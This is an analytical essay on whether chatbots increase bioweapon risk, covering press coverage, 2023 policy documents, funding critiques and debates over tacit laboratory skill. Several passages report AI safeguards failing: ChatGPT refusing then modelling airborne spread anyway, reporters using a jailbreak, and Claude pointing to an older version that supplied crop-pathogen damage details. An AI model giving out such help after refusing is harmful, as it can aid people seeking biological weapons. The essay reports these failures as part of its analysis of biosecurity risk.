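In a November 2023 article about the evidence, a Semafor reporter concluded that there was not yet enough to show that language models would increase the risk of bioterrorism, especially compared with a search engine. She was still waiting for RAND's final results.

The reporter began with an older panic over bomb recipes on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein tried to outlaw publishing them in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. Congress eventually banned it in narrow circumstances, apparently without much effect. The reporter pointed out that homemade bombs had already killed hundreds of people by then, while biological weapons made with a chatbot's help remained hypothetical.

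Semafor also interviewed people whom the June stories had mostly left out. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, argued that AI could not replace hands-on experience with fragile living material. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that nobody can predict how a released pathogen will behave in a population. Semafor also quoted Casagrande, who disagreed and said the models were a lot more capable in science than he had expected.

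One of its arguments, however, did not apply to the MIT exercise. The reporter imagined terrorists using AI to generate thousands of new pathogens and then having to test each one in a laboratory. Such testing is a real obstacle for someone designing a virus, but the MIT class had asked about viruses that scientists had already described. Someone copying a known virus would not have to test thousands of candidates, but would face other difficulties.

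Reassuring headlines could also go beyond the evidence. When OpenAI published its experiment in early 2024, Semafor ran the headline *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*. The participants had only written answers to questions, so the experiment could not show whether creating a weapon had become easier. The more alarming June headlines had also presented findings about information as findings about weapons.

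### Did the coverage influence policymakers?

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in September 2024, Lentzos and colleagues argued that a "slew of reports" followed the Science story and helped to make policymakers "at the highest levels" aware of the issue. Sunak's warning, the summit declaration and Biden's executive order came within five months of the story.

The order of events fits their account, but they offer no interviews or documents showing that any official acted because of a news story. The Senate testimony of Matheny, Altman and Amodei, the box of test tubes and the AI companies' private briefings could also have prompted officials to act. The clearest link, reported by Science|Business, is that two US senators cited the MIT study when they asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to look into the risk. But the senators may or may not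 have learned of the study from the press.

In an article sponsored by the US State Department, Lentzos and colleagues were mainly concerned about hype. They quoted headlines such as Vox's "ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy" and argued that a narrow focus on AI could distract from other biological threats. Semafor had attributed the same words to an Oxford researcher, but editors often write the headlines for outside contributors, so the researcher may not have chosen them.

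Fifteen months later, the critics' own account of the exercise still contained errors. They wrongly described the participants as undergraduates and called the exercise a "thought experiment", although the students had questioned real chatbots. They also placed the Science story a few weeks after OpenAI's system card, when the gap was about three months. They asserted that anyone with above-average search skills could find much or all of the information. That may well be true, but they had no more experimental evidence for this baseline than the people they were criticising.

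It is unknown whether the coverage changed what the public believed. Neither Lentzos and colleagues nor the news reports cite a survey on this, and a count of frightening headlines doesn't measure public belief.

### The chatbot transcripts of 2026

By 2026, researchers had published controlled experiments, but a frightening conversation with a chatbot could still make news. In April, Dance's New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* described conversations that Esvelt, Relman and others had shared with the newspaper. Like the MIT classroom exercise, these conversations had no comparison group.

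The report mostly added evidence about safeguards. ChatGPT refused to help Esvelt model how biological material spreads through the air, on the grounds that the answer would be "too easy to repurpose for harm". It then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city anyway. OpenAI replied that this did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm. That may be right, but ChatGPT still gave the answer it had refused to give, and one transcript is enough to show that the safeguard failed.

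New York Times reporters also tested the chatbots themselves, using a standard jailbreak to get ChatGPT to discuss the virus from the White House demonstration. When they asked about a microbe that attacks crops, Claude refused and suggested an older version of itself, which described in detail when the disease would do the most damage. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said the company offered older models on purpose because they were less likely to provide harmful information.

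There was less evidence about how useful the chatbots' answers would be. A scientist in the Midwest, who asked to remain anonymous, got 8,000 words of instructions from Google's Deep Research for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. He judged that they were not entirely accurate but could significantly help someone with bad intentions. Nobody compared the instructions with what a person could have put together using a search engine. Google said its newest models would no longer answer that request.

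One case in the article involved a 35-year-old doctor whom police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested in August 2025. They accused him of trying to extract a lethal toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the newspaper that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. The case bears on whether people with violent aims will turn to chatbots, which experts' demonstrations cannot show. It does not show whether ChatGPT helped him more than a book would have. OpenAI said that, judging from public reports, he had asked for information already available online.

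The article opens with Relman, who was so shaken by a chatbot's answers that he went for a walk. Much later, it mentions research, including a study backed by AI companies, that found chatbots help novices learn some laboratory skills but are not particularly helpful with the full range of tasks needed to make a virus. It also reports that most experts still considered a major catastrophe unlikely. Those few lines are more useful than the opening scene to a reader who wants to know what a novice could do.

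The word "scientists" in the headline was an important qualification, because the people who got these answers already knew what to ask. Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) carried a second headline, "Chatbots Are Quietly Teaching How to Build Bioweapons", that did not mention who was being taught. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) kept the word and reported that an attack would still take significant expertise.

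AI also wrote one of the summaries, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). This entry in a database of AI incidents is labelled as AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. According to the entry, the chatbots provided "detailed, step-by-step instructions" for creating and deploying biological weapons. In the newspaper's report, however, "step-by-step" was part of the Midwestern scientist's request to Google, and he had found mistakes in the answer.

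Similar stories followed in 2026. In July, The Yeshiva World's *AI WARNING* relayed a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that some users had obtained sensitive information about biological threats despite restrictions meant to prevent it. In September, The New York Times covered what Anthropic had seen its customers do, rather than demonstrations. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reported that the company had stopped research by scientists who used its models but could not determine whether their purpose was legitimate. The headline's "possible efforts" reflects that uncertainty, but the article's first sentence calls the same work "potential plots", although a plot requires intent, which Anthropic could not establish.

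## How biology moved to the top of policy and model assessment

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, some of them in biological risk, in August 2022. Anthropic wrote on 26 July 2023 that its biology project had taken six months, so the work must have begun around January. By the time Soice and colleagues reported the MIT classroom exercise in June, both companies were testing their models for biological misuse, and OpenAI had published some of its results.

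Amodei's Senate forecast also came too late to have started the trend. On 21 July, four days before the hearing, AI companies promised at the White House to test their systems for "some of the most significant sources of AI risks, such as biosecurity and cybersecurity". Anthropic may have helped to get biosecurity named. It wrote that it had been "pleased to advocate for and join in" the commitments and had been sharing its findings with the government, but it did not say which parts it had argued for.

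The paper on the classroom exercise came out several weeks before the White House commitments, so it could have influenced them. But officials had other reasons to worry by then. Casagrande had shown them the box of test tubes that spring, and Matheny and Altman had both warned Congress about AI and new biological agents. According to The New York Times, Esvelt both conceived the exercise and prepared the box. Even proof that he influenced the White House would therefore not show that his paper did.

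There is better evidence that the two episodes publicised a priority others had already set. Developers kept their transcripts private, so the exercise provided a paper that people outside the companies could cite. Two senators did so when they asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate. Amodei forecast when the risk might arrive, and Inglesby cited a news report on the hearing in his November testimony.

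### The wording of the 2023 documents

Governments and developers wrote biology into several documents that autumn. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September, set out when the company would apply stronger safeguards. Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. Vice President Kamala Harris delivered her *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) at the US embassy in London on 1 November. At the UK summit on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December.

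| Document | Biological wording | Named or closest source |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July | "Biosecurity and cybersecurity" | Anthropic had advocated for the commitments |
| Anthropic's policy, September | Safety levels modelled loosely on US biosafety levels | Credits ARC Evals, an AI testing group |
| Executive order, October | "A particular focus on biological weapons" | No study or testimony cited in its section on AI safety, but a concern with non-experts like that of the MIT paper |
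| Harris, November | "AI-formulated bio-weapons" | None named, but close to Matheny's and Altman's warnings |
| Bletchley Declaration, November | "Especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology | None cited |
| OpenAI's framework, December | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Refers to the White House commitments and to responsible scaling policies |

Biden's executive order comes closest to the classroom exercise in its concern about non-experts. It defined a category of powerful models partly by the risk of "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Soice and colleagues had the same concern, but OpenAI had already raised it in its GPT-4 system card in March.

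A model could fall into Biden's category even if its developer had added safeguards, whereas Amodei's written forecast applied only if safeguards were absent. The order's approach makes sense for open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards, a problem on which Biden also ordered a public consultation. Gopal and colleagues ran their hackathon in the same month as the order, so it is unlikely to have inspired a provision in such a long document.

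Companies developing these models had to report their safety tests to the government. Until official testing guidance existed, the reports had to cover any red teaming on whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, obtain and use biological weapons. Biological weapons came first on the list of risks to cover, ahead of hacking, influencing events and self-replication, and the list did not include chemical or nuclear weapons.

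Other parts of the order probably had different origins. The reporting rules initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the limit was 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Neither the MIT students nor Amodei had been discussing these specialised models. Biden also ordered a framework to encourage DNA synthesis screening, and told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grant holders buy from companies that follow it. Soice and colleagues had also recommended screening, but the idea was much older than their paper.

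Biden also asked for better evidence. He gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to produce these weapons. He also told the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The government still had to decide how to measure uplift. In *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked what framework experts would use to judge biological risk "with and without AI tools".

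The MIT students had found viruses that scientists already knew about. Harris described a different danger, since "AI-formulated" weapons are presumably ones that AI has devised. In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments wrote that people did not fully understand the capabilities of the most advanced models, and they resolved to build "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks. They did not mention weapons or novices.

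The lack of citations proves little, because politicians rarely cite research in speeches and declarations. Similar wording is weak evidence too, since these documents may draw on the same private briefings and reports.

The developers were more open about what had shaped their frameworks. Anthropic borrowed the idea of safety levels from the rules for biology laboratories, where precautions increase with the danger of the organisms, and used it as an analogy for all the risks its policy covered. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said a framework from ARC Evals had inspired the approach, and thanked the group particularly for help testing what models could do autonomously.

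Before the UK summit, OpenAI announced a new team to track several dangers and called the empirical understanding of catastrophic risk "nascent". The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* listed the four categories in OpenAI's December framework as cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. The weapons category covered biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological threats. Biology became more prominent in the second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, nearly two years after the Senate hearing, which put "Biological and Chemical capabilities" first of three categories.

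### Following the citations

The blogger 1a3orn tried to find out how much evidence supported such documents. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn followed all the biological citations in a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research organisation. The paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release with open weights. 1a3orn chose it partly because four people in AI policy had praised it, though a reader pointed out that all four were its co-authors.

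Some of the citations were background. Two papers described AI systems that could plan or carry out chemistry experiments, but human experts had supplied much of the knowledge. In one, the experts had built 17 tools for GPT-4 to use. 1a3orn argued that anyone able to set that up probably didn't need the model. Another citation, a statement from a meeting held by a group called Helena Biosecurity, mostly cited official documents and also drew on the MIT paper.

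A second group of citations led to OpenAI and Anthropic. The policy paper cited the GPT-4 system card to support the claim that models could reduce the expertise needed to make dangerous pathogens. But the passage was about biochemical compounds already described online, and 1a3orn thought this suggested that GPT-4 added little to what was available on the internet. The paper also mentioned a tester who had used GPT-4 to design and order a new molecule. The tester had connected the model to several specialised chemistry and search tools, and the chemicals were similar to a cancer drug.

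The policy paper cited both Anthropic's post about its biology project and a Washington Post article on Amodei's testimony, but both relied on the same undisclosed tests. The blogger 1a3orn accepted that Anthropic's conclusions were "more than zero evidence" of a future danger, but considered them a poor basis for law because nobody outside the company could examine how it had reached them.

The remaining citations were to research papers. Sandbrink's overview called the risks "still largely speculative". One of its four paragraphs on chatbots mainly described the MIT exercise, which the policy paper also cited directly twice. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had cited the exercise elsewhere for the claim that chatbots could give people "step-by-step instructions" for creating deadly pathogens, although the exercise had not tested that kind of guidance.

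1a3orn's tracing therefore supports the limited conclusion that the exercise did not start the testing but became the public evidence that other authors cited when they wanted more than a company's own claims. A busy official could have seen it cited in several reports and reasonably assumed that several groups of researchers had reached the same result.

The blogger went too far in claiming that, apart from Anthropic's private work, none of the work behind the citations could have produced a reassuring answer. OpenAI's testers could have found GPT-4 useless and said so, even though they did not reliably measure how much it helped beyond what a search engine provides.

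### The charge against Open Philanthropy

Much of this work had the same funder. 1a3orn listed these grants from Open Philanthropy:

- about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the authors of the MIT paper worked
- $500,000 to the think tank behind Helena Biosecurity
- $77,000 to Sandbrink
- at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety
- at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI

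These add up to about $11 million, although 1a3orn put the total at tens of millions or more. Over four-fifths of the listed money went to the two policy organisations that cited the research. The same foundation therefore paid for both the evidence and its use in policy papers. Readers have good reason to count the sources carefully, but the funding doesn't show that the foundation asked for a particular result.

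Several people disputed the charge. One argued that 1a3orn had criticised the policy paper for failing to prove something it never claimed, and pointed to a footnote saying that the paper did not claim existing models were too risky or predict how risky the next generation would be. The paper called on developers to assess the risks and be willing to withhold a model whose dangers outweighed its benefits.

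1a3orn admitted that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but replied that the paper was inconsistent. If the paper made no predictions, its advice not to release a model whose risks outweigh its benefits was something everyone already believed. Yet elsewhere the paper called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to cause extreme harm, and it made specific policy recommendations. One co-author agreed that there was valid criticism of the biological research the paper cited and of how strongly it made its case.

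Others defended Open Philanthropy. An employee of one organisation it supported said that staff there usually chose their own projects. A sceptical paper that 1a3orn had praised was by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Open Philanthropy had also supported. The paper argued that developing and testing a weapon is a much greater obstacle than learning the basic science.

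This is strong evidence against the idea that the foundation paid only for alarming conclusions. A different problem is that hardly anyone concerned about AI risk seems to have discussed the sceptical paper. 1a3orn could find no mention of it on the two main online forums where that community discusses research, or even on the institute's website. One reader suspected that the lack of discussion had more to do with which topics interested people in AI safety than with what funders wanted.

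### Other reasons for choosing biology

Biology might have become a priority even without these papers because a pandemic could be so destructive. An infectious disease can spread around the world, unlike a chemical or radiological attack, which harms people near it. 1a3orn used the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people, to argue that the benefits of open models might outweigh the added danger. Critics answered that anthrax was the wrong comparison because the main fear was a virus that spreads from person to person. Even a small chance of a global pandemic could justify more attention than a larger chance of an attack that kills a few people.

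COVID-19 had made that danger easy to imagine and had left the US government with more people and institutions devoted to biological threats. By the end of Biden's term, the White House had up to 30 people working on biological security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. Biden's order sent the National Academies' study to several senior officials, including the head of the White House pandemic office. But Harris did not mention COVID-19 in her speech, and neither did the governments at Bletchley, so its influence on them is only a reasonable guess.

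Governments also had long experience with national security threats. Anthropic gave this as a reason for cooperation, calling national security an area governments were "naturally familiar with". They already employed people who understood biological weapons and could handle secret information. Few agencies had comparable experience with chatbots that deceive their developers, a danger Anthropic expected to emerge later.

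Familiarity also helps to explain why biology so often appeared beside cybersecurity, as it did in the White House commitments, Harris's speech, the Bletchley Declaration and OpenAI's risk categories. Governments were used to treating both as security threats. That habit can explain the concern about hacking, which a classroom exercise about viruses can't. It doesn't explain why Biden's order gave biological weapons more attention than chemical or nuclear ones. The possible scale of a pandemic explains that better.

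Developers also had a practical reason to focus on biology. A virologist can write a question, decide what counts as a correct answer and put the same question to every new model. A fair test of political manipulation is harder to write because the result depends on how people react. Anthropic described its biology work as a "test project" for a method it hoped to use in many other fields. It first asked experts what information was dangerous, how someone would combine it and how accurate it needed to be, then developed automated tests from their knowledge.

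Anthropic estimated that specialists would need more than 100 hours to examine one subject area properly. But once a company has a good set of questions, repeating them takes much less work than running a new experiment with people. Because biology is easier to examine than other risks, it can wrongly appear to be better understood.

### Acting before proof

Acting before there is proof can be justified, because developers can't recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it, and a government that waits for a successful attack will act too late. Anthropic argued that the weak early signs offered a chance to prepare "before they become acute". One person who replied to *Propaganda or Science* added that if open models became good enough to help cure cancer, they could probably help with biological weapons too.

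Another person thought that Gopal and colleagues' hackathon, despite its flaws, was enough to justify temporary regulation while researchers ran better tests. A third denied that it was evidence of increased risk. They disagreed partly about what "evidence" means. In the broad sense, an observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false.

By that standard, an experiment without a comparison group can provide evidence, but that evidence may be very weak. Suppose participants would gather alarming information 95% of the time if chatbots added a lot to the danger, and 90% of the time if chatbots added almost nothing. Someone who saw participants gather such information should then raise their estimate of the chance that chatbots add a lot from 10% to only about 10.5%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the best case for precaution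 in 2023 was based on the pace of AI progress and the size of the possible harm, and why the two exercises added little to it.

Precaution also requires an estimate of the risk. Suppose, using invented figures again, that an epidemic costing $1 trillion has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and that a safeguard costing $10 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard's expected benefit is $50 million a year (½ × 1/10,000 × $1 trillion), so it is worth buying. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected benefit falls to $5 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs. An expensive measure therefore needs better evidence than a cheap one, which can be sensible even when the evidence is poor.

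1a3orn mainly worried that supposedly temporary rules would become permanent and gradually cover smaller models. The reader who had suggested the rules proposed a time limit or a fixed review date, but expected that better tests would confirm the danger and the restrictions would stay. 1a3orn replied that many campaigners already wanted lower limits and that regulators tend to be cautious.

The Trump administration revoked Biden's 2023 order. Most of its biological provisions had been fairly modest. Biden asked for studies, reports and better screening, and did not ban open-weight models. The evidence available at the time justified these measures, especially since some of them would produce better evidence, but it did not justify a ban on releasing model weights, which would have burdened researchers and companies much more.

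### Was the attention misallocated?

Harris herself warned against concentrating too much on catastrophic threats. After mentioning biological weapons, she described an older person who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. These harms, unlike a chatbot-assisted attack, were already happening, and she asked whether they weren't "existential" for the people concerned.

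Lentzos and colleagues made a similar argument about threats within biology. They welcomed the new money and initiatives, but thought that debates about AI could draw senior officials' attention away from other biological risks. They also noted that in July 2023, the month of Amodei's hearing, British intelligence experts had compared AI's abilities to those of an extremely junior analyst. That was a judgement about intelligence work, and a model might be better or worse at virology. Lentzos and colleagues wanted a more structured assessment of the danger, carried out by governments, independent experts or an advisory body under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons.

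Others thought policymakers were worrying about the wrong kind of AI. One reader of 1a3orn's essay argued that a catastrophic attack would probably require a new virus, so specialised biological design tools mattered more than chatbots, and that restricting those tools would interfere with far fewer people than banning open language models. Biden's lower computing threshold for models trained on biological sequences was partly consistent with this argument. 1a3orn asked why people were so focused on language models when scientists publish dangerous information directly.

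These criticisms are plausible, but the critics did not show what other work had lost money or staff because of the concern about chatbots. Some of the attention also helped with older problems. Biden's order promoted DNA synthesis screening, which is useful whether or not chatbots add to the danger. The case for misallocation is stronger for expert time, because few people understand both AI and biological weapons, and writing questions for chatbots takes them away from other work.

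### Official attention in 2026

When Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration focused on removing obstacles to AI development. The White House biosecurity team shrank quickly, and former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that at times nobody there worked exclusively on biosecurity. The administration also removed all staff from the pandemic office, then revived it in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. According to the Council on Strategic Risks, biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024, fell slightly in the first year of Trump's new term and would fall further under his proposed budget.

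Developers did not follow the government in this. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI decided that its models were close to the level it calls "high" in biology, at which a model could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. It briefed the administration and invited more than 50 government experts to a meeting in San Francisco that July. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Biological testing, which companies had begun voluntarily, was now part of how OpenAI complied with the law.

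In 2026, as in 2023, concern about biology grew alongside concern about hacking. The White House became more interested again after new models proved able to break into computer networks, and officials who had opposed government oversight of unreleased models began to support it. By August, OpenAI had held briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies. Politico reported that the White House was also starting an initiative with its cybersecurity office and a senior health official.

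Scientists still disagreed about how serious the biological danger was and how soon it might arrive. Relman, who had worked on pandemic response in the Biden White House, said he was "getting very frustrated". Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks thought the worst outcomes were still some way off and there was time to prepare. Some researchers worried about too much caution, and in August Anthropic loosened the biological restrictions on its most powerful model after scientists complained that the restrictions hindered legitimate work.

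DNA synthesis screening had made less progress. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a policy meant to make companies check who was buying genetic material. Trump told officials to replace it by August 2025, and a White House official called the old policy inadequate and technically limited. A year after the deadline, the Trump administration had not published a new one.

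## Past weapons programmes and the importance of hands-on skill

Governments and terrorist groups tried to make biological weapons for decades before chatbots existed, and most had little success. Sceptics of the 2023 warnings argue that a lack of information was seldom the main obstacle. If they are right, a chatbot that supplies information would leave the main obstacles in place.

### Interviews with weapons scientists

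Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the George Mason University researcher whom Semafor interviewed in 2023, has made this case in detail. For her research on the former American and Soviet programmes, she and a colleague interviewed technicians and managers as well as scientists. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* draws on these interviews and on archival documents. Reviewers in a roundtable hosted by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, agreed that her empirical work was outstanding.

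Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that skill in ordinary biology does not easily transfer to making weapons. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she described a Soviet facility that opened in the 1970s with leading virologists on its staff. They needed about five years to learn the work, even though experienced weapons scientists from another facility trained them. American scientists, who had no predecessors to learn from, told her they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough about the organisms they were using.

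Much of what they had to learn was tacit knowledge. Biologists may say that cells look "happy", for example, without being able to explain what they see. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also described a young researcher from Belgium who spent about a year at a New York laboratory learning to make one cell preparation. He succeeded there but couldn't repeat it at home, and the scientists could only guess that the water was different. She added that experience with one organism may help little with another, so a group that fails with one and switches to another has to start again.

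Organisation matters too, because no one person has all the necessary skills. A secret programme keeps its scientists apart to avoid detection, which stops them from solving each other's problems. Its leaders also tend to choose loyal people over competent ones. In South Africa's programme, a dentist with no background in biology ran one of the facilities. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concluded in *Barriers to bioweapons*, an article that preceded the book, that even gathering the right information and expertise does not guarantee success.

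In 2024, Lentzos and colleagues argued that bioweapons developers face a long process of trial and error. Unlike nuclear materials, which behave predictably, living organisms evolve and react to their surroundings and to how people handle them. The researchers therefore thought that information alone was not enough, and that learning to handle a pathogen throughout this process was a greater barrier than obtaining it.

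A former Soviet scientist told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in an interview that terrorists could easily make a certain weapon. When she asked him to describe each stage, he kept thinking of further skills and specialists they would need, and he decided that it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. Specialists who judge a chatbot's answers could also underestimate the skill required, because they may not notice what they are adding from their own experience.

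The interviews are good evidence that the work was hard for people in these programmes, but weaker evidence about how hard it would be for a small group today. A military needs a weapon that works reliably in war, while a terrorist may settle for much less. Lentzos and colleagues mention a cult that poisoned salad bars with salmonella, an attack they call basic. The attack shows that causing some kinds of biological harm takes far less skill than making a military weapon.

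Lentzos and colleagues also reason that if these weapons were easy to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have achieved satisfactory results. This argument depends on how many seriously tried. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, biosecurity professionals give Olvera another reason attacks are rare, which is that diseases are hard to aim or time and a bomb usually serves an attacker better. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim adds that most people don't want to commit terrorism. A lack of motive would keep attacks rare even if the laboratory work were easy, so we can't infer from their rarity how much skill the work takes.

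### Three explanations for Aum Shinrikyo's failure

Both sides often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had also tried and failed to make biological weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is a detailed study of its weapons work. According to NTI, a US organisation that works to reduce threats from weapons of mass destruction, the research included extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row.

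In June 2023, Sandbrink used the case to argue that chatbots were already dangerous. In the abstract of *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, he wrote that models such as GPT-4 could supply information that "could have enabled historical biological weapons efforts to succeed". His main example was Seiichi Endo, the cult's lead biological researcher, who had a doctorate in virology but apparently did not appreciate the difference between a microbe and the poison it produces. Sandbrink asked GPT-4 about this and got an answer that could have corrected the mistake.

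In the version that 1a3orn quoted later that year, Sandbrink more cautiously calls the misunderstanding "one hypothesised factor" in the failure. 1a3orn considered the passage reasonable but speculative.

Sandbrink also gave evidence for a different explanation. In another of the cult's projects, Endo had the relevant written methods but still failed, most likely because he lacked tacit knowledge. Sandbrink thought an AI assistant might have helped here too, by adapting the instructions to Endo's laboratory and suggesting what had gone wrong. But he left open whether advice in words would be enough for people with less laboratory experience.

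Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the failure to inexperience and secrecy. In the podcast, she said the head of the cult's programme had some expertise in biology, but not in the organisms he had chosen. This fits Sandbrink's account, in which Endo had trained in virology but the cult was working with bacteria.

| Explanation | What must be true of the cult | What must be true of chatbots |
|---|---|---|
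| Missing knowledge | Endo held the mistaken belief, and it was the main thing stopping him | They would correct such a mistake when a textbook or search engine would not |
| Lack of practice | The cult would have failed even with the right facts | Their advice cannot replace practice or greatly shorten it |
| Poor organisation | The same people would have done better in an open, well-run laboratory | They do little to reduce the need for a team |

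The third column lists what each side needs to draw its conclusion about AI. Sandbrink's conclusion also requires Endo to have asked a question that exposed his mistake, and people rarely ask about things they believe they understand. A chatbot might have corrected him anyway while answering something else, which a textbook can't do, but he would then have run into the next problem.

The cult's success with sarin is a useful comparison because secrecy and a demand for loyalty presumably affected its chemists as well. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study of the cult. He said that a person with the right training can follow a recipe for chemical weapons, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". This suggests that the cult's biological work in particular went badly because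 of a lack of practice rather than the way the cult was organised, but it doesn't prove it, since the cult may simply have had better chemists than biologists.

One group's failure can't show which of the three explanations is right, because the group would have failed under any of them. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to run the programme again with better information and nothing else changed. The members' memories can't fully replace that experiment, because if practical skill is hard to put into words, a person who lacked it may not know that this was why he failed.

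### Can a chatbot teach hands-on skill?

*Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) was the most direct challenge to the sceptics. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. In their view, this supposed barrier consists of many separate abilities, and a language model can describe much of what each one involves.

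Brent and McKelvey's first piece of evidence is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no formal scientific training who built a bomb in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia author's review of the RAND paper, he learned mostly from online sources and repeatedly solved unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey claim that his chemical work was more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. They also reviewed past efforts to write down how scientists make viruses. From these cases, they listed "elements of success", such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures, that a model could explain in words.

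Brent and McKelvey then questioned three 2024 models, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, about producing live poliovirus, which they used as a test case for other viruses. They judged the models' guidance accurate. In the final version, which RAND published that December under nearly the same title, they conclude that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons".

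The Breivik case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work without a teacher, so inexperience is not necessarily a permanent barrier. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of overall success. But with three tries at every step, the chance of success rises to 87.5% for each step and about 39% for all seven (0.875⁷). This assumes that the person notices each failure and that each new try has the same chance as the last. A novice who keeps making the same mistake gains nothing from trying again, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that a failed attempt can waste weeks or months of work.

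However, the case is weaker evidence about chatbots. Breivik had no chatbot, so his success suggests that persistence and the internet can be enough, which leaves less for AI to add. He also worked with chemicals, and if Danzig and Lentzos and colleagues are right about living organisms, a complicated chemical procedure may still be more predictable than a simple biological one. A single success or failure also doesn't show how many others tried.

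The conversations about poliovirus also don't show that a person could follow accurate instructions. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the virologist Michael Imperiale objected that producing a dangerous virus is not so simple. The article adds that working out why a delicate experiment failed is an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. *Bio hazards* reports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

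Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "tacit". By one definition in the RAND paper, knowledge stops being tacit once someone can express it in words. Much of what laboratories pass on in person may therefore be unwritten rather than tacit. OpenAI has tested models on this kind of knowledge with multiple-choice questions, some of which are meant to be answerable only by people who have tried the procedure. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reported that every model it tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for experts with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. These results show that the models can answer many questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge, but not whether their users would have the necessary manual skill.

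In the podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley used an example from physics to show the difference between information and hands-on skill. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such good measurements of sapphire that Western scientists suspected them of lying. A Soviet scientist later showed British colleagues how to get them by greasing the thread that held the sapphire with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. A chatbot could pass on that fact in one sentence, but the British scientists still needed about a year of practice to match the results, partly because the amount of oil had to be right.

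Some tacit knowledge is held by groups. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists learn to judge which papers to take seriously by talking within small expert communities, which language models cannot currently access. A person relying on a chatbot might therefore get an accurate summary of a method that specialists privately distrust.

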